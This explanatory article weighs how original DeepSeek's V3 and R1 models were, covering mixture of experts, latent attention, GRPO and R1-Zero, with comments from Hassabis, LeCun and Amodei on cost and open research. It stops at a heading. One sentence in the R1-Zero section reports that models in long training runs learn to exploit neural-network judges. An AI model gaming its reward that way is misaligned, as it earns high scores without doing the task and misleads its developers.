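# How Google DeepMind and Meta leaders judged the originality of DeepSeek's work

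## What did DeepSeek publish, and which parts of it were new?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models and publishes their weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Two of its models drew worldwide attention. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, came out on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further to work through problems step by step, followed on 20 January 2025, according to DeepSeek's release list (2026). R1 rivalled the leading American reasoning models, and DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run cost under $6 million.

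On 27 January 2025 investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost about 17% of its market value that day because investors feared that developers might need far fewer chips than expected. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, said DeepSeek's R1 model contained no new scientific advance. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it a success for open research.

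Whether they were right depends partly on what "original" means, and a work can be original in at least three ways. It can establish a new scientific principle. The Transformer, the 2017 design by Google researchers that V3 still uses, is about as close to that as this field gets. A work can also contribute a new method within a framework that other people built. Or it can combine or engineer familiar ingredients so that they work together at a scale or price nobody had managed before. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, but most of what DeepSeek published fits fairly clearly into one of them.

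### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An old design called the mixture of experts makes this possible.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, working mostly at Google Brain, trace it back to 1991. Their own contribution was a layer of up to thousands of small networks, the experts, plus a gating network that picks a handful of them for each input. The output is

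$$y=\sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is its weight. The gate keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets every other weight to exactly zero, and the computer can skip any expert with zero weight. Capacity therefore grows with the number of experts while the cost stays roughly tied to $k$. In one test Shazeer and colleagues held computation constant, with four experts active per word, and raised the total to 4,096 experts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 24%.

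Seven years later, in *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) criticized how others had since used the idea. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to cover unrelated material, and several learn the same common knowledge. The DeepSeek researchers made two changes. First, they split each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which takes the same amount of computation but allows many more combinations. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 gives 120 possibilities, while choosing 8 out of 64 gives about 4.4 billion. Second, they set aside a few shared experts that run for every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the common knowledge. Their 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 2 7B with about 40% of the computation.

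The idea of shared experts was not entirely DeepSeek's. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype to Rajbhandari and others in 2022. They add that the earlier team approached it as an engineering problem while their own team approached it as an algorithmic one, which is a weak distinction.

V3's method for balancing work among experts has a better claim to novelty. Shazeer and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that a gate tends to choose the same few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. They added a penalty to the training objective to counter this, and most later teams did the same. Such a penalty interferes with the goal of predicting text well. In V3, DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias that affects only which experts the gate chooses. After every training step, the bias is lowered by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raised by the same amount for underloaded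 ones. V3 keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. This is a neat new method within a known framework.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on hardware, puts the model's training computation at about 250 billion operations per token. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, is 2,448 billion.

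### Multi-head latent attention

A Transformer writes one token at a time, and its attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key used for matching and a value that carries the content. It stores a separate pair for each of the many attention "heads" that run in parallel. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, and on long texts memory becomes the bottleneck before arithmetic does.

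Google researchers had already worked on reducing the memory that attention uses. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all heads share a single key and value, and in grouped-query attention, from 2023, groups of heads share them. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) judge that both methods save memory but reduce quality somewhat, in an independent academic assessment titled *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*.

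DeepSeek's alternative, which it introduced with its V2 model in 2024, compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them. A matrix turns the token's internal vector $h$ into a much shorter latent vector $c$, and two further matrices rebuild the keys and values of all heads from it:

$$c=W^{DKV}h,\qquad k=W^{UK}c,\qquad v=W^{UV}c$$

The cache stores $c$ instead of the full keys and values. At run time, the software can fold the matrices that would rebuild them into neighbouring ones, so it never has to write them out in full. But the usual method of marking word order rotates each key according to its position, which prevents this folding. DeepSeek therefore added a small key that carries only the position. All heads share this key, and it is cached alongside $c$. By Wang and Kantarcioglu's formulas, V2 stores about as much per token as two and a quarter ordinary heads would, however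 many heads it has.

Zhao and colleagues report that V3 uses 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. The models also differ in depth and width, so the sevenfold gap between V3 and Llama is not due only to the new attention.

Multi-head latent attention is the strongest case of a new method among V3's components. DeepSeek reported that it performs better than ordinary attention, which is odd because it compresses the keys and values, and compression can only discard information. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the separate position key explains the improvement, but note that DeepSeek published no experiment isolating its effect.

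### Multi-token prediction and the engineering of V3

DeepSeek's multi-token prediction traces directly to earlier work at Meta. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several at once, using one shared network with a separate output head for each of the next $n$ tokens. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one coding benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable ordinary model. The extra heads can also draft tokens ahead for the main one to check, which made generation up to three times faster. The method made small models worse and did not improve multiple-choice scores. The Meta team credited earlier work by Qi and others (2020).

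Zhao and colleagues name the Meta paper as the inspiration for V3's version of the method. Meta's heads made their extra predictions independently, while DeepSeek arranged the predictions in a chain, each building on the one before. DeepSeek reported better benchmark results from this, though Wang and Kantarcioglu note that the chain adds training time, which DeepSeek's tests don't account for. DeepSeek also used the method in a model about fifty times larger than the biggest one Meta had tried it on.

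The lower-level work in V3 is pure engineering. DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and kept higher precision for the sensitive parts. Others had proposed such training before, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that it works on an extremely large model. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips exchange data while they compute. This mattered because its 2,048 Nvidia H800s were a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, but Wang and Kantarcioglu cite a later analysis showing that a simpler schedule could avoid the second copy.

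### GRPO

R1 depended on different ideas, from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. The standard algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO measures whether an answer was better or worse than expected, using a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected score.

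In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) DeepSeek's researchers listed what was wrong with that. The value model is typically about as big as the model in training, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. It also has to make an estimate at every token, although the score usually arrives only at the end of the answer. Their replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how strongly training should favour it, is

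$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 (dividing by four, not three), so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the second and third less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If three of the four were right, each correct answer would get about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right, the comparison provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, that filters out such groups.

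GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. It is a new method within a known framework, a simplification of PPO. Few people outside the field noticed it until R1.

### R1-Zero, and what OpenAI had already shown

R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the experiment that comes closest to a scientific finding. Developers normally start by training a model on many worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this step and applied GRPO directly to V3's base version. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer (for code, one that passed the tests) and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as judge because models in long training runs learn to exploit such judges. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions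 and 16 sampled answers per question.

In the revised version of the paper, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with voting among several answers. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, although nobody had written these habits into the training. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning, which DeepSeek's researchers called an "aha moment".

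"Without worked examples" describes only the final stage of training. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which no doubt included plenty of worked mathematics. R1, the model the public used, did get examples, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek started R1 on a few thousand readable samples, ran reinforcement learning, and then trained it on a selection of the model's own best answers together with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later revised, puts the combined set at around 800,000 samples. A second round of reinforcement learning followed.

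The broad principle behind R1 was public four months before its release. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said that it used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length, and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI did not release the algorithm, the rewards, the data or the raw reasoning text. DeepSeek published the algorithm, the reward rules, many of the settings and the weights, but not the training data. It also showed that simple right-or-wrong rewards are enough to train a model to reason at length, without first fine-tuning it on human solutions, which outsiders could not have known from o1.

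This was a discovery for everyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI may well have known it already, in which case DeepSeek rediscovered it independently with R1-Zero and was the first to publish it. How much credit DeepSeek then gets depends on whether people count only principles that nobody had found before, or also give credit for making a result public so that others can check it.

DeepSeek also used R1 for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It released several small models that had learned from R1's reasoning. V3 itself had a share in this: its finishing stage drew on the outputs of an early R1-series model, so the two families are more entangled than "R1 came from V3" suggests. (American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models too.)

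### From sparse attention to V4

DeepSeek's later papers are mostly about the cost of long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the company added a "lightning indexer", a small and cheap scoring network that rates how relevant each earlier token $s$ is to the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

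Here $q$ and $k$ are short vectors for the two tokens, $w$ weights the indexer's few heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then runs full attention over only a fixed number of top-scoring tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that the main computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The indexer still scores every pair, but this takes relatively little arithmetic. Sparse attention goes back at least to OpenAI's work in 2019, so the new part is again DeepSeek's particular method.

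The next change concerned the connections between layers. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. In 2024 Zhu and others proposed hyper-connections, which widen that signal into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its remedy, which is to force each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify a signal, and the product of two of them has the same property, so stacking more layers does not amplify the signal either. The software produces these matrices by alternately rescaling columns and rows 20 times. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, notes that this added only 6.7% to training time in a 27-billion-parameter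 test.

The V4 models, released in preview in April 2026, combine all this with further compression that merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single cache entries. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. V4 keeps multi-token prediction unchanged from V3 and still uses GRPO, and its optimizer, Muon, comes from other researchers. DeepSeek put V4-Pro roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Raschka's main complaint is that the V4 paper has no ablation study, which tests a model by removing one component at a time. The data, optimizer and attention all changed together, so it is hard to say how well the new attention preserves quality by itself.

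In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. DeepSeek says that the model beats V4-Pro and that its cache takes a quarter of the fast memory the previous generation needed. In the technical blog post *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash*, zartbot (2026) explains that reading takes less computation because the prompt passes through only 20 of the model's 40 layers, and traces this approach to an earlier design named YOCO. DeepSeek released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

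### Who took up the methods

GRPO seems to have spread furthest. *Reasoning Curriculum*, from October 2025, describes it as popular because of its efficiency and the success of R1. Within weeks of R1's release, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presented a way to fit multi-head latent attention into models built with ordinary attention. The start-up Zyphra developed its own compressed attention, which Raschka considers related in spirit, and reported that it outperforms multi-head latent attention at similar compression.

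Researchers have also tried to improve the lightning indexer. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), subtitled "Taming the Lightning", is one attempt. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) is another, and it includes tests of simplified indexers on V3.2. The milder versions changed long-text scores by less than three points. The most drastic one lowered the score on one benchmark by almost 30 points, but distillation reduced that loss to about 5.

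Nearly all of this evidence comes from research papers and open models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the internal design of their strongest systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether those systems use any of DeepSeek's methods.

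## Was Hassabis right that DeepSeek showed no new science and that its cost was exaggerated?

Hassabis commented on DeepSeek twice in two days in Paris, around the AI Action Summit of February 2025. He used the word "exaggerated" both times but about different things, so the two comments are easy to confuse.

On Sunday 9 February, Hassabis spoke at a Google-hosted event. According to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*, he called the model probably the best work he had seen from China, and said that it showed "extremely good engineering" and "changes things on a geopolitical scale". But he saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it, because DeepSeek had used known techniques. He called the hype "exaggerated a little bit".

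On Monday, Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg Television, mostly about cost. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, report that this time he called the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He added that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", that it seemed to have distilled some Western models, and that Google's Gemini was more efficient.

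Most of what Hassabis said holds up reasonably well, although his complaint about exaggerated costs applies more to DeepSeek's audience than to DeepSeek itself, and nobody outside Google can check his claim about Gemini. He also had an obvious stake. A week earlier, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, and DeepSeek's low cost figure had made investors wonder whether anyone needed to spend that much.

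### New science

Hassabis was right about V3 if a scientific advance means a new principle. Its most original parts, multi-head latent attention and the bias that balances work among experts, are new methods within the Transformer framework. But his phrase "known techniques" goes too far, because DeepSeek developed both methods itself. It would have been fairer to say that DeepSeek combined known techniques with a few new ones, none of which changed how researchers understand language models.

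R1 is a harder case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published that September, do claim a scientific result, namely that reinforcement learning alone can bring out reasoning in a language model. They started from the hypothesis that human examples may limit what a model can discover, and their stage-by-stage scores give this some support. R1-Zero, which skipped such examples, averaged 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The first intermediate version of R1, which had learned from a few thousand readable examples, managed only 59.0%. Several further rounds of training brought the finished R1 to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero, and on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions R1-Zero still did better, by 75.8% to 71.5%. (Guo and colleagues blame the drop on the small number of examples,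 which is not quite the same as saying that human examples get in the way.)

Hassabis could reply that OpenAI had already built o1, and that DeepMind specialised in systems that learn by trial and error without human examples. Its program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 purely by playing against itself. This reply is only partly convincing, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it was not obvious that rewarding correct final answers would be enough to produce long written reasoning.

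R1 was influential. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been partly inspired by it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, says that R1 "kick-started a revolution". But R1's method may have been influential because it was public, whether or not it was new. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, says that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", and also that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside its models. Hassabis's verdict that DeepSeek showed no new science therefore holds for R1 only if a published result doesn't count as new when a rival had already reached it privately.

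### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous cost figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek priced each GPU hour, which is one chip running for one hour, at $2.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
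| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The sum is consistent with the other numbers DeepSeek gave. It reported 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take 2,664,000 GPU hours, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek actually paid, but even at $4 an hour the total would be only about $11 million.

The costs that the sum leaves out matter much more. DeepSeek wrote that the sum covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". The table counts only chip time, so it also omits salaries and data collection.

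Hassabis told Bloomberg that DeepSeek "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round". That was accurate, and DeepSeek had said so more than six weeks earlier, directly after the cost figure in the introduction of its report. DeepSeek did promote its low costs heavily, and it has not published what the rest of the development cost, but the exaggeration came from people who mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of developing the system.

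A similar confusion arose in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that the further training of R1 had cost $294,000. Scientific American's subtitle said that a start-up had made the model for $300,000, although the article explains that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. Before rounding, the two amounts total about $5.9 million. The newsletter *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal* adds that DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 chips, which at $2 an hour per chip would mean about 12 days of training. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, another Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory stages. The $294,000 presumably excludes those stages.

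In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800. He estimates that they cost about $1 billion, but warns that nobody can be certain the report is true. If it is, all 50,000 chips together could have completed V3's final training run in about 56 hours. The $1 billion overstates the cost of V3, because the chips are also used for other projects and keep working afterwards. The real cost of developing V3 lies somewhere between the cost of the final run and $1 billion, and outsiders can't narrow it down much further.

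Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. By that figure, DeepSeek spent several times less on its training run. People who compared DeepSeek's $6 million with billions were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

### The efficiency curve

Hassabis gave no argument for his claim that DeepSeek was no outlier, but Amodei had given one about two weeks earlier. Amodei writes that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Most of these improvements raise efficiency by a small factor, perhaps 1.2, while a few raise it by 2 and very occasionally one raises it by 10. He guesses that together they cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold every year.

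Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote, so the trend alone should have made an equally good model three to four times cheaper. Amodei thinks that V3 was not equally good, and he takes off another factor of two for that. This gives

$$\text{expected cost}\approx\frac{\text{cost of the older model}}{4\times 2}$$

V3's $5.6 million cost would be exactly on trend if the older model had cost about $45 million. If the older model had cost $30 million, the trend would predict $3.75 million for V3, making V3 somewhat expensive. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

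Both numbers in the denominator are open to doubt. The fourfold rate is a guess, and the estimate his team published in 2020, which covered only better algorithms, was 1.68 times a year. The factor of two is a competitor's opinion of V3, whereas in DeepSeek's own tests it performed on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If costs halved each year and the two models were equally good, matching a $30 million model a year later should have cost $15 million, and DeepSeek did it for a bit more than a third of that. This would be impressive, but nowhere near the hundredfold saving that some of the coverage implied, so Hassabis was probably right that the claims about cost were exaggerated.

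A model can follow the trend of falling costs and still contain original work, since the trend is made up of such improvements. Amodei credits V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations", particularly in how it handles the KV cache and the mixture of experts. He finds R1 much less interesting and says it essentially replicates o1, which is nearly the reverse of how the public saw the two models. He thinks the real novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. Hassabis had similarly spoken of a change on a geopolitical scale.

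On Sunday Hassabis said that the Gemini 2.0 Flash models were more efficient than DeepSeek's, and on Monday that Gemini was ahead in "training to performance or cost to performance". He gave no figures for either claim, explaining that Google just doesn't talk about it very much. Testing the claim about training would require knowing how much computation Gemini's training used. DeepSeek had published its GPU hours, token count and model size, so anyone could check its side of the comparison. Customers can compare prices, but these don't establish Google's costs, because a company with its income can sell below cost.

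### Distillation

Hassabis said DeepSeek seemed "to have relied on some Western models to distill from", but gave no details. Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group with ties to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data for this purpose, so he may have been relying on news reports.

During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They conceded that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which already contained AI-generated text. DeepSeek acknowledges that some pages held a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models and that V3's base version may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly, but it says it added no synthetic text at that stage of training.

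DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. R1's training also used roughly 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, some of them reused from V3's fine-tuning data. The denial does not cover where all of these came from, and nobody outside the company can check because DeepSeek has not released the data.

Huan Sun nevertheless found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but pointed out that other laboratories had tried to replicate the recipe, and their results suggest that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek therefore had no need to copy, which makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. Copying is also less likely because OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning hidden, which left little of it to copy.

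Even if Hassabis was right about distillation, it would hurt DeepSeek's reputation for low spending more than its claim to new methods. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers benefits from someone else's spending, but can't learn from those answers how to build multi-head latent attention.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The accusations are weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, because they went well beyond that model and came some twenty months after its release.

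### Months behind, and no transformer

By January 2026 Hassabis rated Chinese laboratories more highly, at least as competitors. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) summarizes a CNBC interview in which he said they were months rather than years behind and mentioned Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as capable developers. Three months later, DeepSeek similarly estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. Hassabis still questioned whether Chinese companies could go beyond existing ideas. He said they had produced nothing comparable to the transformer, and he blamed "mindset" more than any technical constraint. In January he also told Bloomberg that the response to DeepSeek was a "massive overreaction".

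This looks like a higher standard than the one he used in Paris, since many results count as a "new scientific advance" without being nearly as important as the transformer. But he may have had the higher standard in mind all along. In the week of the Paris summit, he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that Google had published almost all of its innovations, "including transformers and AlphaGo", and that the modern industry rests on them. In June 2026, a headline from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！*, quoted him as saying that nine-tenths of modern AI's breakthroughs "come from us". His standard, which is based on Google's own history, therefore seems to have stayed roughly the same.

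The test is not very useful for telling DeepSeek apart from its rivals, because most Western laboratories would fail it too. OpenAI could arguably pass for its early work on scaling and later for o1, but Anthropic, Meta and xAI all build on an architecture that came from Google. DeepMind also built on that architecture, since it was separate from the Google researchers who invented the transformer and merged with Google Brain only after ChatGPT appeared. Ideas on this scale are also so rare that going a few years without one is weak evidence about any country's mindset. The people behind them also change employers. Phoenix reports that a competitor had just hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and led the 2017 work on mixture of experts that DeepSeek built on.

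A rival explanation for the lack of Chinese breakthroughs is a shortage of chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American giants within three to five years at under 20% because of the difference in computing infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie. Lin was talking about overtaking, not discovery, but the two are connected because a laboratory that is short of chips has fewer to spare for experiments that will probably fail. Amodei disagreed in DeepSeek's case, writing in 2025 that it was not substantially more constrained by chips than American companies, though he expected the gap to grow.

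In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and Alphabet, told staff about the changes on 5 August in a message that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) marked the occasion with *DeepMind往事* (2026), a retrospective by a writer who works at a Chinese AI laboratory. The writer admits that Chinese developers are following a path that DeepMind opened, and that much of their work pays tribute to DeepMind or imitates it. *DeepMind往事* also recounts how Hassabis underrated language models while OpenAI used Google's transformer to build ChatGPT.

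## Why did LeCun call DeepSeek a win for open research and not for China?

LeCun gave his verdict about two weeks before Hassabis did. Around 24 January 2025, a few days before the sell-off, he wrote a post on Threads, Meta's social network, and Kellogg reproduced it on Bluesky. LeCun addressed people who saw DeepSeek's performance and concluded that China was surpassing the United States in AI. He told them they were reading it wrong and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He explained that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open source, such as Meta's PyTorch and Llama, and that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's work because it was published too.

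LeCun also wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas" and built them on other people's work. He gave DeepSeek more credit for originality than Hassabis did with the phrase "known techniques", and his description fits V3 better, although LeCun didn't say which ideas he meant.

LeCun posted again after the sell-off. Capacity's *Meta's AI chief* quotes him calling the market's reaction "woefully unjustified" and blaming a "major misunderstanding" about what the big technology companies were buying. He argued that much of the money was going into inference (running finished models for users) rather than training. Serving billions of people takes a lot of computation, and he expected it to take more as AI systems gained reasoning, memory and an understanding of video.

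The argument has a gap, because DeepSeek's latent attention had also made inference cheaper. LeCun also had to assume that demand would grow faster than costs fell, which so far seems to have happened. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) puts expected capital spending by the big American technology companies at $1 trillion for 2026.

### The debt to PyTorch and Llama

PyTorch is a free software library for building and training neural networks. LeCun was right that DeepSeek used it, and DeepSeek confirmed in April 2025 that its training software relies on it. But nearly everyone uses PyTorch, including OpenAI, which adopted it as its standard in 2020, so it can't explain why an open laboratory did well against closed ones.

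DeepSeek drew most heavily on Llama at the start. In *DeepSeek LLM*, the January 2024 paper on its first general language model, DeepSeek wrote that the detailed design largely followed Llama's. It trained the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens rather than starting from Llama's weights. Meta had itself assembled Llama's design from other people's work, and the first Llama paper credits the main components to GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the open GPT-Neo project. Much of what DeepSeek took from Llama was therefore older published research, some of it from companies that did not release their models' weights.

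V3 keeps several of those components but replaces Llama's attention with latent attention and most of its ordinary layers with a mixture of experts. Of Meta's work, V3 draws most directly on the paper on multi-token prediction, which LeCun didn't mention.

The R1 release included six small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, two starting from Llama's weights and four from those of Alibaba's Qwen models. The full R1 contains no Llama weights. So LeCun was right that DeepSeek had benefited from Llama, but by January 2025 it was also building on open models from another Chinese company.

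### Open weights and open source

LeCun called DeepSeek's models open source, but strictly speaking they are open-weight. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, explains that anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of an open-source model also releases the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. Few companies release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

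DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. But it withheld the training data and the full training code, and within days Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild them. Meta's Llama is also an open-weight model, but Lambert points out that its licence adds conditions on branding and use. R1 was therefore more open than the Meta models LeCun credited.

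The missing data only slightly weakens LeCun's claim that everyone can profit. Companies can run R1 with just the weights and permission to use them, and researchers can try GRPO from the paper alone. The data matters mostly to people who want to check DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, including whether the model learned from OpenAI's outputs.

### Did open models surpass proprietary ones?

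In January 2025, open models had at most matched proprietary ones. DeepSeek's own tests put R1 0.6 points ahead of OpenAI's o1 on the 2024 AIME and 4.2 points behind it on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. R1's clear advantage was price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

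In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each open model, he counted from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well on a combined index to the day the open model's weights were released.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
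| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

R1's 130-day gap goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its preview of o1. Llama 3.1 had been closer to the frontier six months earlier, so by this index, open models had lost ground when LeCun announced their triumph. Raschka's figures may understate the real gap, because closed laboratories can reach a score privately before they release anything.

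Other measurements also put open models behind, by varying amounts. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the period from January 2026. It found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, longer than DeepSeek's own estimate. The results least favourable to R1 come from unfamiliar tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested models on unusual machine-learning tasks and found that, 11 months after o1's preview, no open model had caught up with it.

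LeCun wrote "are surpassing", and he may have meant a direction more than a result. Mozilla's figures give this reading some support. They concern the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but their limit doubles every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level after

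$$\frac{\log_2 1.74}{1/3.9-1/5.5}\approx 11\ \text{months}$$

Mozilla, which promotes open AI, calls its calculation simplified, and extrapolating two exponential curves for a year is risky. Epoch's averages show no such narrowing. Guancha's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026) quotes a Chinese state television version of LeCun's remark in which open source is "catching up" with closed source, a more accurate claim than his original one.

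Open models do lead in some kinds of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. But those figures don't include customers who go directly to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Meta's interest, and free help for a rival

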